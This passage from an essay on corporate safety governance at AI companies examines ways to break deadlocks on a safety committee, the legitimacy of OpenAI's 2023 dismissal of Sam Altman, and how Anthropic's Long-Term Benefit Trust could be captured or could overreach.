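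A casting vote is quick and works at any hour, but it gives one person the most power on the questions that divide the committee. The Speaker of the British House of Commons limits this power by convention, voting in a tie to allow further debate where possible and otherwise against any change that lacks a majority. A safety committee could adopt a similar written rule, under which its chair could use the casting vote to delay a release but not to approve one.

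### Referring a deadlock to someone else

A company can send a tied question to people outside the committee. Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian if the directors are too divided for the board to act, the stockholders cannot end the division, and the business faces irreparable injury. This would rarely help with a tie over a release, since a lawsuit takes at least weeks and a delayed launch seldom threatens a company's survival.

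An arbiter chosen by the company in advance could work faster. Arbiters are best suited to narrow questions, such as whether testers tried hard enough to make a model misbehave. Whether the remaining risk is worth taking is a question of values, and an outside laboratory has no special authority to answer it. The company also needs a default for the days before the ruling, because if the release goes ahead, the arbiter may be ruling on a model that millions of people already use.

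Anthropic has adopted a referral rule for its founders. Lichtenberg reports that if no majority of the seven co-founders agrees on how to use the share that carries their 50.1% of the vote, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares, which the public can buy. If Class A shareholders split 70 to 30 on a proposal, the founders' votes split 70 to 30 too, and the Class A result stands. The founders lose control when they disagree, which gives them a reason to compromise. The rule covers shareholder votes, so it would seldom affect a model release, but a safety committee could similarly let a panel of outside experts decide when its own members are deadlocked.

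A tie-breaker should have less at stake in the decision than the people who are tied. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, September 2026) described a plan to give employees a special class of stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The registration statement limits this stock, called Class E, to "certain limited matters". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees know the company well, but many also own ordinary shares in it, so they would be poorly placed to decide whether to delay a profitable model.

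### A pause that expires

A tie could also trigger an automatic pause of, say, two weeks. This suits disagreements that new evidence might settle. If two members think a model can help someone build a weapon and two think the test was misleading, the committee can order a better test and vote again when the results arrive.

If the pause simply expires, members who favour release can keep voting the same way and wait, and if it renews without limit, members who favour delay can do the same. One solution is to end the pause only after managers have delivered the evidence the committee asked for, and then hold a second vote. Sharma similarly proposes that a company specify in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive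 cannot release the model first and explain later.

The rules still need a default outcome if a second vote is tied. The safer default is to extend the pause for a new and more capable model, and to allow an update that mostly repairs an existing model, with close monitoring.

A company that has promised customers a launch date and rented computers for it may be unable to afford even a short pause. Sharma recommends that the finance chief model a 90-day delay, including its effect on cash, customer contracts and pay, before the board approves a launch. He offers 90 days as a stress test, not as a standard length for a pause. Board members will find it easier to vote for a delay if they know the company can survive it.

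### A right for any two members to force a review

A minority can also have a limited power to slow a release down. Suppose each of five members independently objects to a dangerous model with probability 0.6 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. The number of objections needed for a review then has these effects:

| Objections needed | Dangerous models reviewed | Safe models reviewed |
|---|---|---|
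| 1 | 99% | 41% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 | 68% | 1% |

If one objection is enough to delay a model, the committee catches nearly every dangerous model but also delays two in five safe ones. Requiring two objections still catches 91% of the dangerous models and delays far fewer safe ones. The exact figures depend on the assumed probabilities. Correlated judgements would narrow the gaps, because members who make the same mistake will miss the same models.

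The power to demand a review is weaker than a veto. A review could delay a release for ten days, require managers to answer the objections in writing and end in a vote of the full committee. Two members could then make their colleagues reconsider a release without being able to block it for months. The company would have to prevent them from demanding one review after another, for instance by requiring new evidence for a second review.

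Recusals weaken this right too. If two of the five members step aside, two objections are a majority of the remaining three, and the chance of reviewing a dangerous model falls from 91% to 65%. Allowing a single objection to trigger a review in that case raises the chance to 94%, but 27% of safe models would also be reviewed. Seating two unconflicted alternates would preserve the original odds, if the alternates are as alert as the members they replace.

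## Legitimacy: the 2023 removal of OpenAI's chief executive

A body can have a quorum and enough votes and still find that nobody will carry out its decision. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

A decision is legally valid if the body had the power to make it and followed the rules that bind it. The procedure is fair if the people affected could put their side to someone impartial beforehand. The decision is accepted if the people who must carry it out comply. If a safety committee lawfully orders a model halted without hearing the managers who built it, the decision is valid but the procedure is unfair. If engineers then leave the model running, the decision also lacks acceptance.

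A decision is not legitimate just because staff obey it. They may obey a decision they consider unfair because they need their jobs, or oppose a fair one because it costs them money.

### Why a hearing matters to people who lose

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on settling disputes, which they described in *Procedural Justice* (1975). People, even those who lost, thought a procedure fairer and were more satisfied with the verdict when each side could present its own case. The psychologist Tom Tyler extended the work to the police and courts in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), for which he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents. Their view of the authorities depended less on whether they had got what they wanted than on whether officials had listened and seemed neutral.

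A hearing can make a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot change the result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley describe an experiment in which the experimenter set 179 students a goal for a piece of work. Some could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of having a say.

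Students in a laboratory have little to lose, but for *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), Lind and other colleagues later interviewed 996 people who had recently lost their jobs. About 17% of those who felt the process had been unfair brought a claim for wrongful dismissal, compared with about 1% of those who felt it had been fair. People with stronger claims may also have felt worse treated, which could explain some of the gap. Neither study covered staff who object to somebody else's dismissal and can threaten to leave together.

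### How four of six directors dismissed Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three members were Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has revealed much of what happened. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever approached her with concerns about Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She attributed the removal to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern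 of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman told the court that he was honest.

Much of the evidence in the 52-page memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Sutskever testified that he sent it only to the three outside directors because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

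On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. According to Brockman's post on X, Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call at noon the next day, and Brockman learned minutes later that he had lost his own board seat. Because the four had signed the document before the call, the call could not serve as a hearing.

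The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it but gave no details, Robison (2023) reported that afternoon.

Four of six directors were enough for a quorum under Delaware's default rule, but they had to hold a meeting unless the other two also signed a written consent or OpenAI's own rules allowed otherwise. An outside review later concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman. The published summary does not discuss the form of the vote, but the decision was probably valid, and its legal form was not why it was reversed.

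### Five days of resistance

According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were telling employees by phone that there had been "an evil coup". By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Sutskever recalled that the directors held brief talks that weekend about a merger with Anthropic.

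On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. The same day, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Fan and Nguyen put the first count at nearly 670 signatures from a staff of 700. The total passed 750 within days, according to Field. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a later interview with Murati, puts the staff at about 770, which would mean about 97% signed.

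The letter's signatories objected to the procedure as well as the result. They wrote that "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" had jeopardised their work, and that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. They also asked for two new lead independent directors, so they were not rejecting board oversight altogether.

Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. He testified that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

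Murati's change of position probably hurt the board more than any other signature, because she had supplied much of the evidence and was supposed to run the company. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her testimony that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve as interim chief executive, but would not tell her team how much her own concerns had contributed to it. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Both women had reason to defend their own conduct, but their accounts agree that the board announced its decision before it had secured the public support of the person who would have to carry it out.

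### What the outside review found

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The lawyers found that the old board had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry and without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond to its concerns. They also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But they concluded that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons, and Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

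The new directors had taken office under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in a finding that his return was right. But the date on the dismissal document and Sutskever's testimony support the criticism of the procedure independently of the review. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

The review found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This contradicts the common account of the 2023 dismissal, in which a safety-minded board was trying to stop a dangerous model.

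The trial evidence shows that the lack of trust extended to safety procedures. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed releases. Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. David Schizer, an expert on non-profits whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board could not accept a false claim that a model needed no safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe.

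Murati described her concerns as "completely management related". Sutskever conceded that he had only second-hand knowledge of whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review and what Altman had wanted. He had not spoken to the company lawyer involved.

### The argument that the exclusions made the decision illegitimate

Critics of the dismissal can argue as follows.

1. A board's decision is legitimate only if the board followed a fair procedure.
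2. A fair procedure lets every director take part and lets anyone accused of wrongdoing answer.
3. Altman and Brockman made up a third of the board, and the other four deliberated without them.
4. Altman had no chance to answer the board's concerns before the four signed.
5. No emergency required the board to skip these steps.
6. The dismissal was therefore illegitimate.

The second premise is weak because it treats taking part in a decision and answering an accusation as one right. A chief executive has a personal stake in a vote on their own dismissal. Schizer described choosing and evaluating the chief executive as a particularly important duty of a non-profit board, and directors can hardly do this honestly with that person in the room. Partly for this reason, the New York Stock Exchange requires the outside directors of listed companies to meet regularly without managers.

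Brockman's exclusion is harder to defend from the public record. The announcement made no accusation against him, and a chair would normally run such a meeting. But he worked under Altman, and Sutskever testified that he had also written a memo criticizing Brockman. If the four directors intended to remove Brockman as chair, he had a stake in the decision too. They could reasonably have asked him to step aside, but they should have told him why and recorded the reason.

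The same reasoning creates a problem for Sutskever, who also reported to Altman, brought the accusations and then voted on them. If he had left the room as well, the three outside directors would have been one short of a quorum of four, so Altman and Brockman could have prevented any vote on Altman's dismissal by staying away. Sutskever could instead have attended and abstained, because three votes are a majority of four directors present.

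These replies do not refute the fourth premise. The directors could have given Altman a hearing and still kept him out of the decision by telling him the main allegations, listening to his answers and then deliberating without him.

The main dispute is whether there was time for a hearing. The review found no product emergency, which supports the fifth premise. The directors would reply that warning Altman was itself dangerous. He had influence over staff and investors, and Sutskever testified that he and Altman had earlier discussed asking Toner to leave the board. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, one of the four, the board could have split three to three. That risk justified secrecy while the directors collected evidence. It is a weaker reason for denying Altman even a day to reply once they had their four votes, because they had to face his supporters anyway.

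### The objectors' financial stakes

Most of the people who objected had money at stake. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman (Fortune, 2024). Many employees held equity, and press reports at the time described a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A collapse of the company would have stopped that sale.

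Microsoft's assurance of jobs for everyone made the employees' threat to leave more credible. Employees who signed the letter risked little, because they could move to Microsoft with the same colleagues and managers. Those who refused could have been left at a company with almost no staff, and each new signature made refusing riskier. The number of signatures is therefore weaker evidence of employees' opinions of Altman than it seems.

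A financial motive doesn't show that the objections were wrong, and the review later agreed with the employees about the procedure. Some of them may have cared mainly about the research, or may have believed that OpenAI could not advance its mission without its staff. Sutskever, who held equity, testified that he had not been worried about losing it. By May 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News, but that figure is weak evidence of what he expected in 2023.

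The decision also affected people other than OpenAI's employees and investors. The board had a duty to a mission of benefiting all of humanity, but the public could not put pressure on it as employees could by threatening to resign. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission, and he disagreed. Her position was coherent for a non-profit director, but it gave employees with shares and careers at OpenAI little reason to accept the board's authority.

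A board should recognize that it needs staff to accept a decision in order to carry it out, but it should not treat their acceptance as proof that the decision is right. If it counted every threat to resign as evidence that a decision was illegitimate, employees with equity would have a veto that no rule gives them.

### Which changes might have altered the result

Written reasons would probably have helped most. The board's statement was accurate but so vague that staff and outsiders came up with their own explanations. On Sunday the directors issued a second statement, accusing Altman of a "lack of transparency" that undermined their supervision, again without examples. They could have cited a few incidents that would not have exposed a confidential witness, such as the release of ChatGPT without notice to the board. Employees might still have thought these too minor to justify firing him,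 but they would have been arguing about what Altman had done.

A hearing would have made the procedure fairer and tested the evidence. Sutskever testified that he had relied on Murati's word for several allegations and had not thought to check them with the other people involved. He now sees second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further. At a hearing, Altman might have disproved some of the claims or confirmed others, and the directors would have known before the announcement which of their reasons would withstand scrutiny.

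Outside counsel could have organised this inquiry. The old board had some advisers, since the review included interviews with them, but the company's own lawyers worked under the chief executive the board was judging. An outside firm could have questioned Murati and asked her to confirm her account in writing, which would have made it harder for her to distance herself from it later. It could also have prepared the directors for legal threats. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner accused OpenAI of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore Altman.

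Each side could question the other's motives. D'Angelo ran a business that used OpenAI's models, Toner's seat had been under discussion, and Murati stood to gain the top job from evidence she had supplied. None of this proves that anyone acted improperly, but a conflict review with a short record of these interests, and of why each director could still vote, would have given the board an answer when the questions came. On its own, it would have won over few employees, because their letter was about the board's process and competence, not D'Angelo's chatbot business.

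No hearing or memo could have removed the employees' equity, Microsoft's job offer or OpenAI's dependence on its staff and Microsoft. The board also had no replacement whom the staff would follow. Fairer procedures tend to make losses easier to accept, but the experiments do not show that this effect outweighs a large financial loss when people can easily leave. The best argument that procedure could have changed the result concerns Murati and Sutskever, who had both supported the concerns about Altman but turned against the board within days. If a fuller inquiry had persuaded them to defend the decision in public, employees would at least have heard the case from leaders they knew. However, Murati says she acted to stop the company from falling apart, and better evidence might not have removed that fear.

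### A vote to pause a model

A pause is in some ways easier to accept than a dismissal. Nobody has to lose a job or a reputation, and the decision can rest on test results that engineers can examine. The committee can also lift the pause if new evidence shows it was mistaken. The 2023 dispute was about trust in a person, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI's staff would revolt against a pause based on a specific danger.

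A board that dismisses a chief executive can appoint someone else to run the company, but a pause needs continuing cooperation, usually from the same chief executive who wanted the release. Engineers also have to keep the model switched off while customers complain and competitors launch their own. Stokel-Walker distinguishes between having the legal right to intervene and actually intervening. Intervening depends on the people who control the servers, so a committee should know before it votes who they are and whether they will follow its order.

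Before a planned release, the committee should hear from the managers and the testers, then deliberate without anyone who has a conflict. If it decides to pause the release, it should have written reasons ready when it announces the decision, including the result that caused concern and the evidence that would end the pause. Some details of a dangerous ability have to stay secret, but staff with clearance can see them and tell colleagues whether the evidence is sound. The head of testing should agree in advance to explain the findings. Otherwise the committee could repeat the old board's mistake of relying on an insider's evidence without knowing whether the insider would stand by it in public.

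In an emergency the committee has to stop the model first, but it should hear the managers within a day or two. The experiment with the 179 students gives some reason to think a late hearing is still worth holding. That hearing would be worth more than the students' comments, because the committee could still change its decision.

A company needs to address the financial pressure long before any vote. It can write contracts that let it delay a model for safety reasons without penalty, and it can avoid bonuses that depend on a launch date. It can also ask its largest investors to agree in advance not to hire staff who leave over a safety pause, though competition law may limit such a promise and rivals could still recruit them. A safety committee cannot make these arrangements in the week of a launch, when employees are already counting on the money and Microsoft, or a company like it, can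 offer them all jobs.

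## How a safety body can be captured

OpenAI's employees and investors forced its board to publicly reverse itself within five days. A company can also capture a safety body slowly, without any dispute that outsiders would notice, until the body serves the people it is meant to check. This can happen without bribery, even if every meeting has a quorum and every conflicted member steps aside. Members may owe their seats to the managers, hear mostly the managers' side and gradually adopt their view of which risks are reasonable.

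A company can influence who joins the body, who leaves it and how long seats stay empty. It can control what members learn and when. If none of that works, someone with more power can rewrite the body's rules or overrule it. Anthropic built its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to resist most of these methods, and its record since 2023 gives some idea of which defences work.

### What the trust controls

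The trust has the same legal purpose as Anthropic, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the registration statement. Before the listing, Anthropic had to warn them of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. Outside the marginal-risk procedure, they affect a release mainly through their advice and their choice of directors.

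If Anthropic's trust decides by simple majority, just three of its five trustees can choose four directors, who are a majority of the board. If the quorum is three and a majority of those present can decide, two trustees are enough. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026, so neither the trust's quorum nor any recusal rule was public.

### Choosing the members

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, trustees have elected their successors. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in the first selection could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. By October 2026, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the original five still serving.

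When trustees elect their own successors, managers have no formal control over appointments. But no outsider can correct a bad choice, and trustees may keep choosing people who think as they do.

Research on ordinary companies suggests that directors' behaviour depends partly on who was in charge when they arrived. In *Co-opted Boards*, Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen (2014) studied large American listed companies from 1996 to 2010. They called directors who joined after the chief executive took office "co-opted", on the theory that chief executives influence appointments and new directors feel some loyalty in return. On average, a little under half of a board's directors were co-opted.

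On boards with more co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive, the chief executive was less likely to lose the job for poor performance. The chief executive's pay was higher but no more closely tied to results, and the company invested more. Co-opted directors who passed the usual tests of independence behaved as though they were not independent. The study cannot rule out other explanations, since a talented chief executive may outlast most of the board and also deserve higher pay. It did not measure safety decisions, but these, like decisions on dismissal and pay, may require a board to oppose the chief executive.

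Nearly all of OpenAI's independent directors are co-opted by this measure. Of the ten on the Foundation's board, only Adam D'Angelo was a director before the deal that brought Sam Altman back in November 2023. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so its outside directors count as co-opted too. But the measure does not distinguish directors whom managers proposed from those the trust found itself. If the trust finds its own candidates, the study's results may not apply to the directors it elects.

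Managers may still have some influence over the search for directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq rules, and that Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust makes the final choice for its own four seats, but if the committee also screens candidates for them, a manager helps draw up the shortlist.

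### Removing members and hiring them

Trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who annoys the others can lose their seat within twelve months, and no one has to give a reason. Unless the trust agreement prevents it, three like-minded trustees could decline to re-elect the other two and fill both seats. Managers cannot do this themselves, but they would need to persuade only three trustees to do it.

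Longer terms make capture harder. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, for instance, have 14-year terms. But long terms also keep a lazy or captured member in office for years.

The trust can both elect and remove its four directors. This protects a director who votes for an expensive delay, because neither the founders nor investors can take the seat away on their own. But a captured trust could replace a cautious director shortly before a vote. Requiring notice and written reasons would slow this, though it would also slow the removal of a director who was doing the job badly.

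Anthropic's trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company, but it can offer them a job. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But other trustees now know such a move is possible, and any who hope for one have a reason to stay on good terms with the company's managers.

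The usual remedy is a cooling-off period of a year or two between serving as a trustee and working at Anthropic. This would deter some good candidates from becoming trustees, especially those in mid-career, and would keep Anthropic from hiring people who know its work and take its mission seriously.

### Leaving seats empty

The trust has been slow to use its main power, electing directors. It was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps did not take the seat until May 2024. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five board members at first, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money.

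One of these steps depended on the board itself. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on LessWrong, recounts that under an earlier charter the trust's power grew after the directors determined that the company had raised $6 billion. By November 2024 the company had raised $13.7 billion. A rule like this lets the people whom the trust will constrain decide when the constraint begins. A fixed date is safer, though it could give an untested trust control of the company.

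The board later grew to seven seats, four of which the trust could fill. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan in April 2026, and Kreps left in May, so its four directors served together for only a few weeks.

The trust itself also had vacancies while Kreps's seat was empty. It had three trustees from August until Christopher Stubbs joined in October, while Anthropic was preparing the largest change to its voting rules since the trust began. If the quorum was a majority of all five seats, one absence would have stopped the trust from acting. There is no evidence that managers caused the delays in filling these seats, and a careful search takes time, but an empty seat weakens the trust even if no one intends it to.

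If the trust left a board seat empty for 90 days, the charter could let a named outsider, such as a retired judge, appoint a temporary director. But the outsider might choose in a hurry and know little about AI. Alternatively, the charter could let the trust's remaining directors share the empty seat's vote. Delaware law permits directors to have unequal votes, and Anthropic's old charter gave the chief executive an extra vote in a tie. Sharing the vote would preserve the trust's majority but reduce its incentive to find a fourth director.

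### Controlling information and timing

A formally independent safety body can still know only what managers choose to tell it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide what to do about a Risk Report before they share the decision with the board and the trust. Trustees who see the decision just before a launch can object, but engineers and customers will already be expecting the release.

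The trust's right to request an outside review, which it gained in April 2026, is a partial defence. A stronger one would let trustees question any employee without a manager present and require managers to deliver test results a fixed number of days before a launch. This would take up staff time and increase the risk of leaks. Trustees might also misread raw results that a manager could have explained.

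Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members in late October 2026 were Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, so no manager has a vote. But neither is an AI researcher, so they need someone to tell them which results are worrying. Under Delaware's default quorum rule, a two-member committee also cannot meet if either member is absent.

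### Rewriting the rules

In the months before its listing, Anthropic asked shareholders to approve a structure that would give the seven co-founders collective control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November 2026. Under the registration statement, a company owned by the founders received a single Class F share immediately before the closing. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and issuing more stock does not dilute it.

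The founders obtained this control without a large stake. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The founders also vote their ordinary shares, so their combined vote is somewhat above 50.1% when they agree. Lichtenberg notes the prospectus's warning that buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

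| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust elects | Four of seven | Four of seven, as a majority of the authorised seats |
| Who elects the other three | Common shareholders elect two, preferred shareholders one | Shareholders generally, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands |
| Who can overrule the trust | Very large majorities of stockholders | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
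| When the special shares end | The founders have no special share | The trust's share has no expiry date; the founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days |

The founders' control protects Anthropic from investors who want it to spend less on safety, but it does not protect a safety body from the founders, who run the company. If the managers and the trust disagree about a release, the founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote, are on the managers' side.

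The founders still cannot use that vote to elect the trust's directors. By default, Delaware law also gives a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, and the trust is the only holder of Class T. Because the trust is promised a majority of the authorised seats, its directors could not be outnumbered by enlarging the board. If the board grew from seven seats to nine, the trust would be entitled to a fifth director.

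As a further safeguard, the earlier charter required at least 75% of the board to approve any change to its provisions on the trust, according to the LessWrong post. On a full board of seven that means six votes, so any two directors could have blocked a change. The drawback of such a rule is that a company cannot easily fix a design that turns out badly, and Anthropic itself calls the trust an experiment.

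A charter also protects only what is written in it, and the rules for how trustees take and lose their seats are in the trust agreement. Whoever can amend that agreement may be able to change who controls the Class T share without changing the share's rights.

### Overruling the trust

From the start, Anthropic let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change its trust and the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company described these "failsafe" provisions in 2023. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained power.

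The percentages are harder to establish. An earlier charter's provisions on the trust's stock named two alternative supermajorities. The first required 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the first series of preferred stock and 75% of the votes of the other preferred stock. The second required 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's own. But loops found that the September 2026 charter also required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock, and that no clause let shareholders overrule the trust. The failsafe was therefore presumably in the unpublished trust agreement.

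These figures don't establish the current threshold, because the old test counted preferred stock and the listed company's charter provides for five classes of common stock. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own class of stock, join them.

Requiring the employees' agreement is better than letting the founders act alone. Staff may care about the mission, and some understand the risks better than any trustee. But they work for the founders, and many own shares whose value a long pause could reduce. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign in 2023 to defeat their board, whereas Anthropic's have a vote. A high threshold might not help much. About 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so even a 90% threshold would not have protected that board.

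Lawsuits are another way to put pressure on trustees. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company can enforce the trust agreement in court, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Somebody has to be able to sue trustees who ignore their duties, but this arrangement gives that right to the company and its stockholders, whom the trustees may have to disappoint, rather than to the public the trust is supposed to protect.

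A buyer could also try to take over the whole company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who said Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to stockholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to refuse, but they could abuse it by citing humanity's benefit when they mainly want to keep their jobs.

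Anthropic has planned for the founders' departure too. Once their special share ends, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with only one group up for election each year. A hostile investor who won every contested seat would usually need two annual elections to gain a majority, and so would shareholders trying to replace a board that had already been captured.

### Fried and Reiter's opposite worry

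Making a body harder for others to control also leaves it freer to do damage itself. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that people concerned about AI companies have neglected this danger. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from investors, then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter call these guardians "agents without principals" because they choose their own successors, whereas investors can replace a normal board if they dislike its decisions.

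Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward directors for raising profits because it can measure profits, but it cannot write a contract that rewards guardians for benefiting humanity because it has no comparable measure of that benefit. Most critics infer that guardians will do too little, because the company depends on investors, business partners, founders and employees with equity. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but they argue that guardians may also do too much and so both harm investors and set back the guardians' mission, a result they call "double trouble".

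Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. The directors could override Unilever on the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about twenty years the two sides settled disagreements in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence.

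Several US states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor became involved and lawsuits followed. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors had wanted to stop sales in Israel and the territories it controls, but their actions led Unilever in 2022 to give the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

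The second example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman, which nearly destroyed the company. Altman came back, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, before the new charter, think Anthropic may have avoided such a crisis because a supermajority of investors could dismiss its trustees. They call this mechanism a "kill switch" and accept that it weakens the trustees' ability to protect the public.

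The paper discloses that Fried has worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of these conflicts. The argument does not depend on that work, but readers can consider it when judging how the paper describes the disputes.

### How far the examples support the worry

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two failures to draw on. OpenAI's is a doubtful example of guardians sacrificing profit for safety, because the outside review attributed the chief executive's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not safety concerns. Ordinary boards, which answer to investors, also dismiss chief executives clumsily.

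The Ben & Jerry's case supports the claim about harm to investors better than the claim about the mission. The directors kept their seats and voting rules, but they failed to stop the sales because Unilever controlled operations and bypassed them. The case is therefore an example of a parent company overriding a body as well as of a body going too far. If the directors had fully controlled the licence, they might have achieved their aim while costing Unilever just as much.

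The prospectus stated that Anthropic's directors must balance profit against other interests and that a trust would elect most of the board, so new stockholders bought on those terms. The people whom a dangerous model might harm have not agreed to anything. This is a good answer to the complaint that guardians spend investors' money, but the public loses too if trustees wreck a careful company and its staff move to a careless one.

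Fried and Reiter also point out that competitors without guardians will take the profitable opportunities that a guarded company gives up. This limits what any single company's pause can achieve, however well its safety body works. It is a reason for industry-wide rules, but only a weak reason to remove guardians from companies that have them.

The danger of a safety body doing too much depends heavily on its powers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a two-week delay would cost roughly $256 million. That is only about 1.5% of the quarter's revenue, and the company can still launch the model afterwards. Dismissing a chief executive, by contrast, can put the whole company at risk within days. Fried and Reiter's warning therefore applies more to a body that appoints and removes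 a company's leaders, as Anthropic's trust indirectly does, than to a committee that can only delay a model.

### Resisting investors, managers and the body's own members

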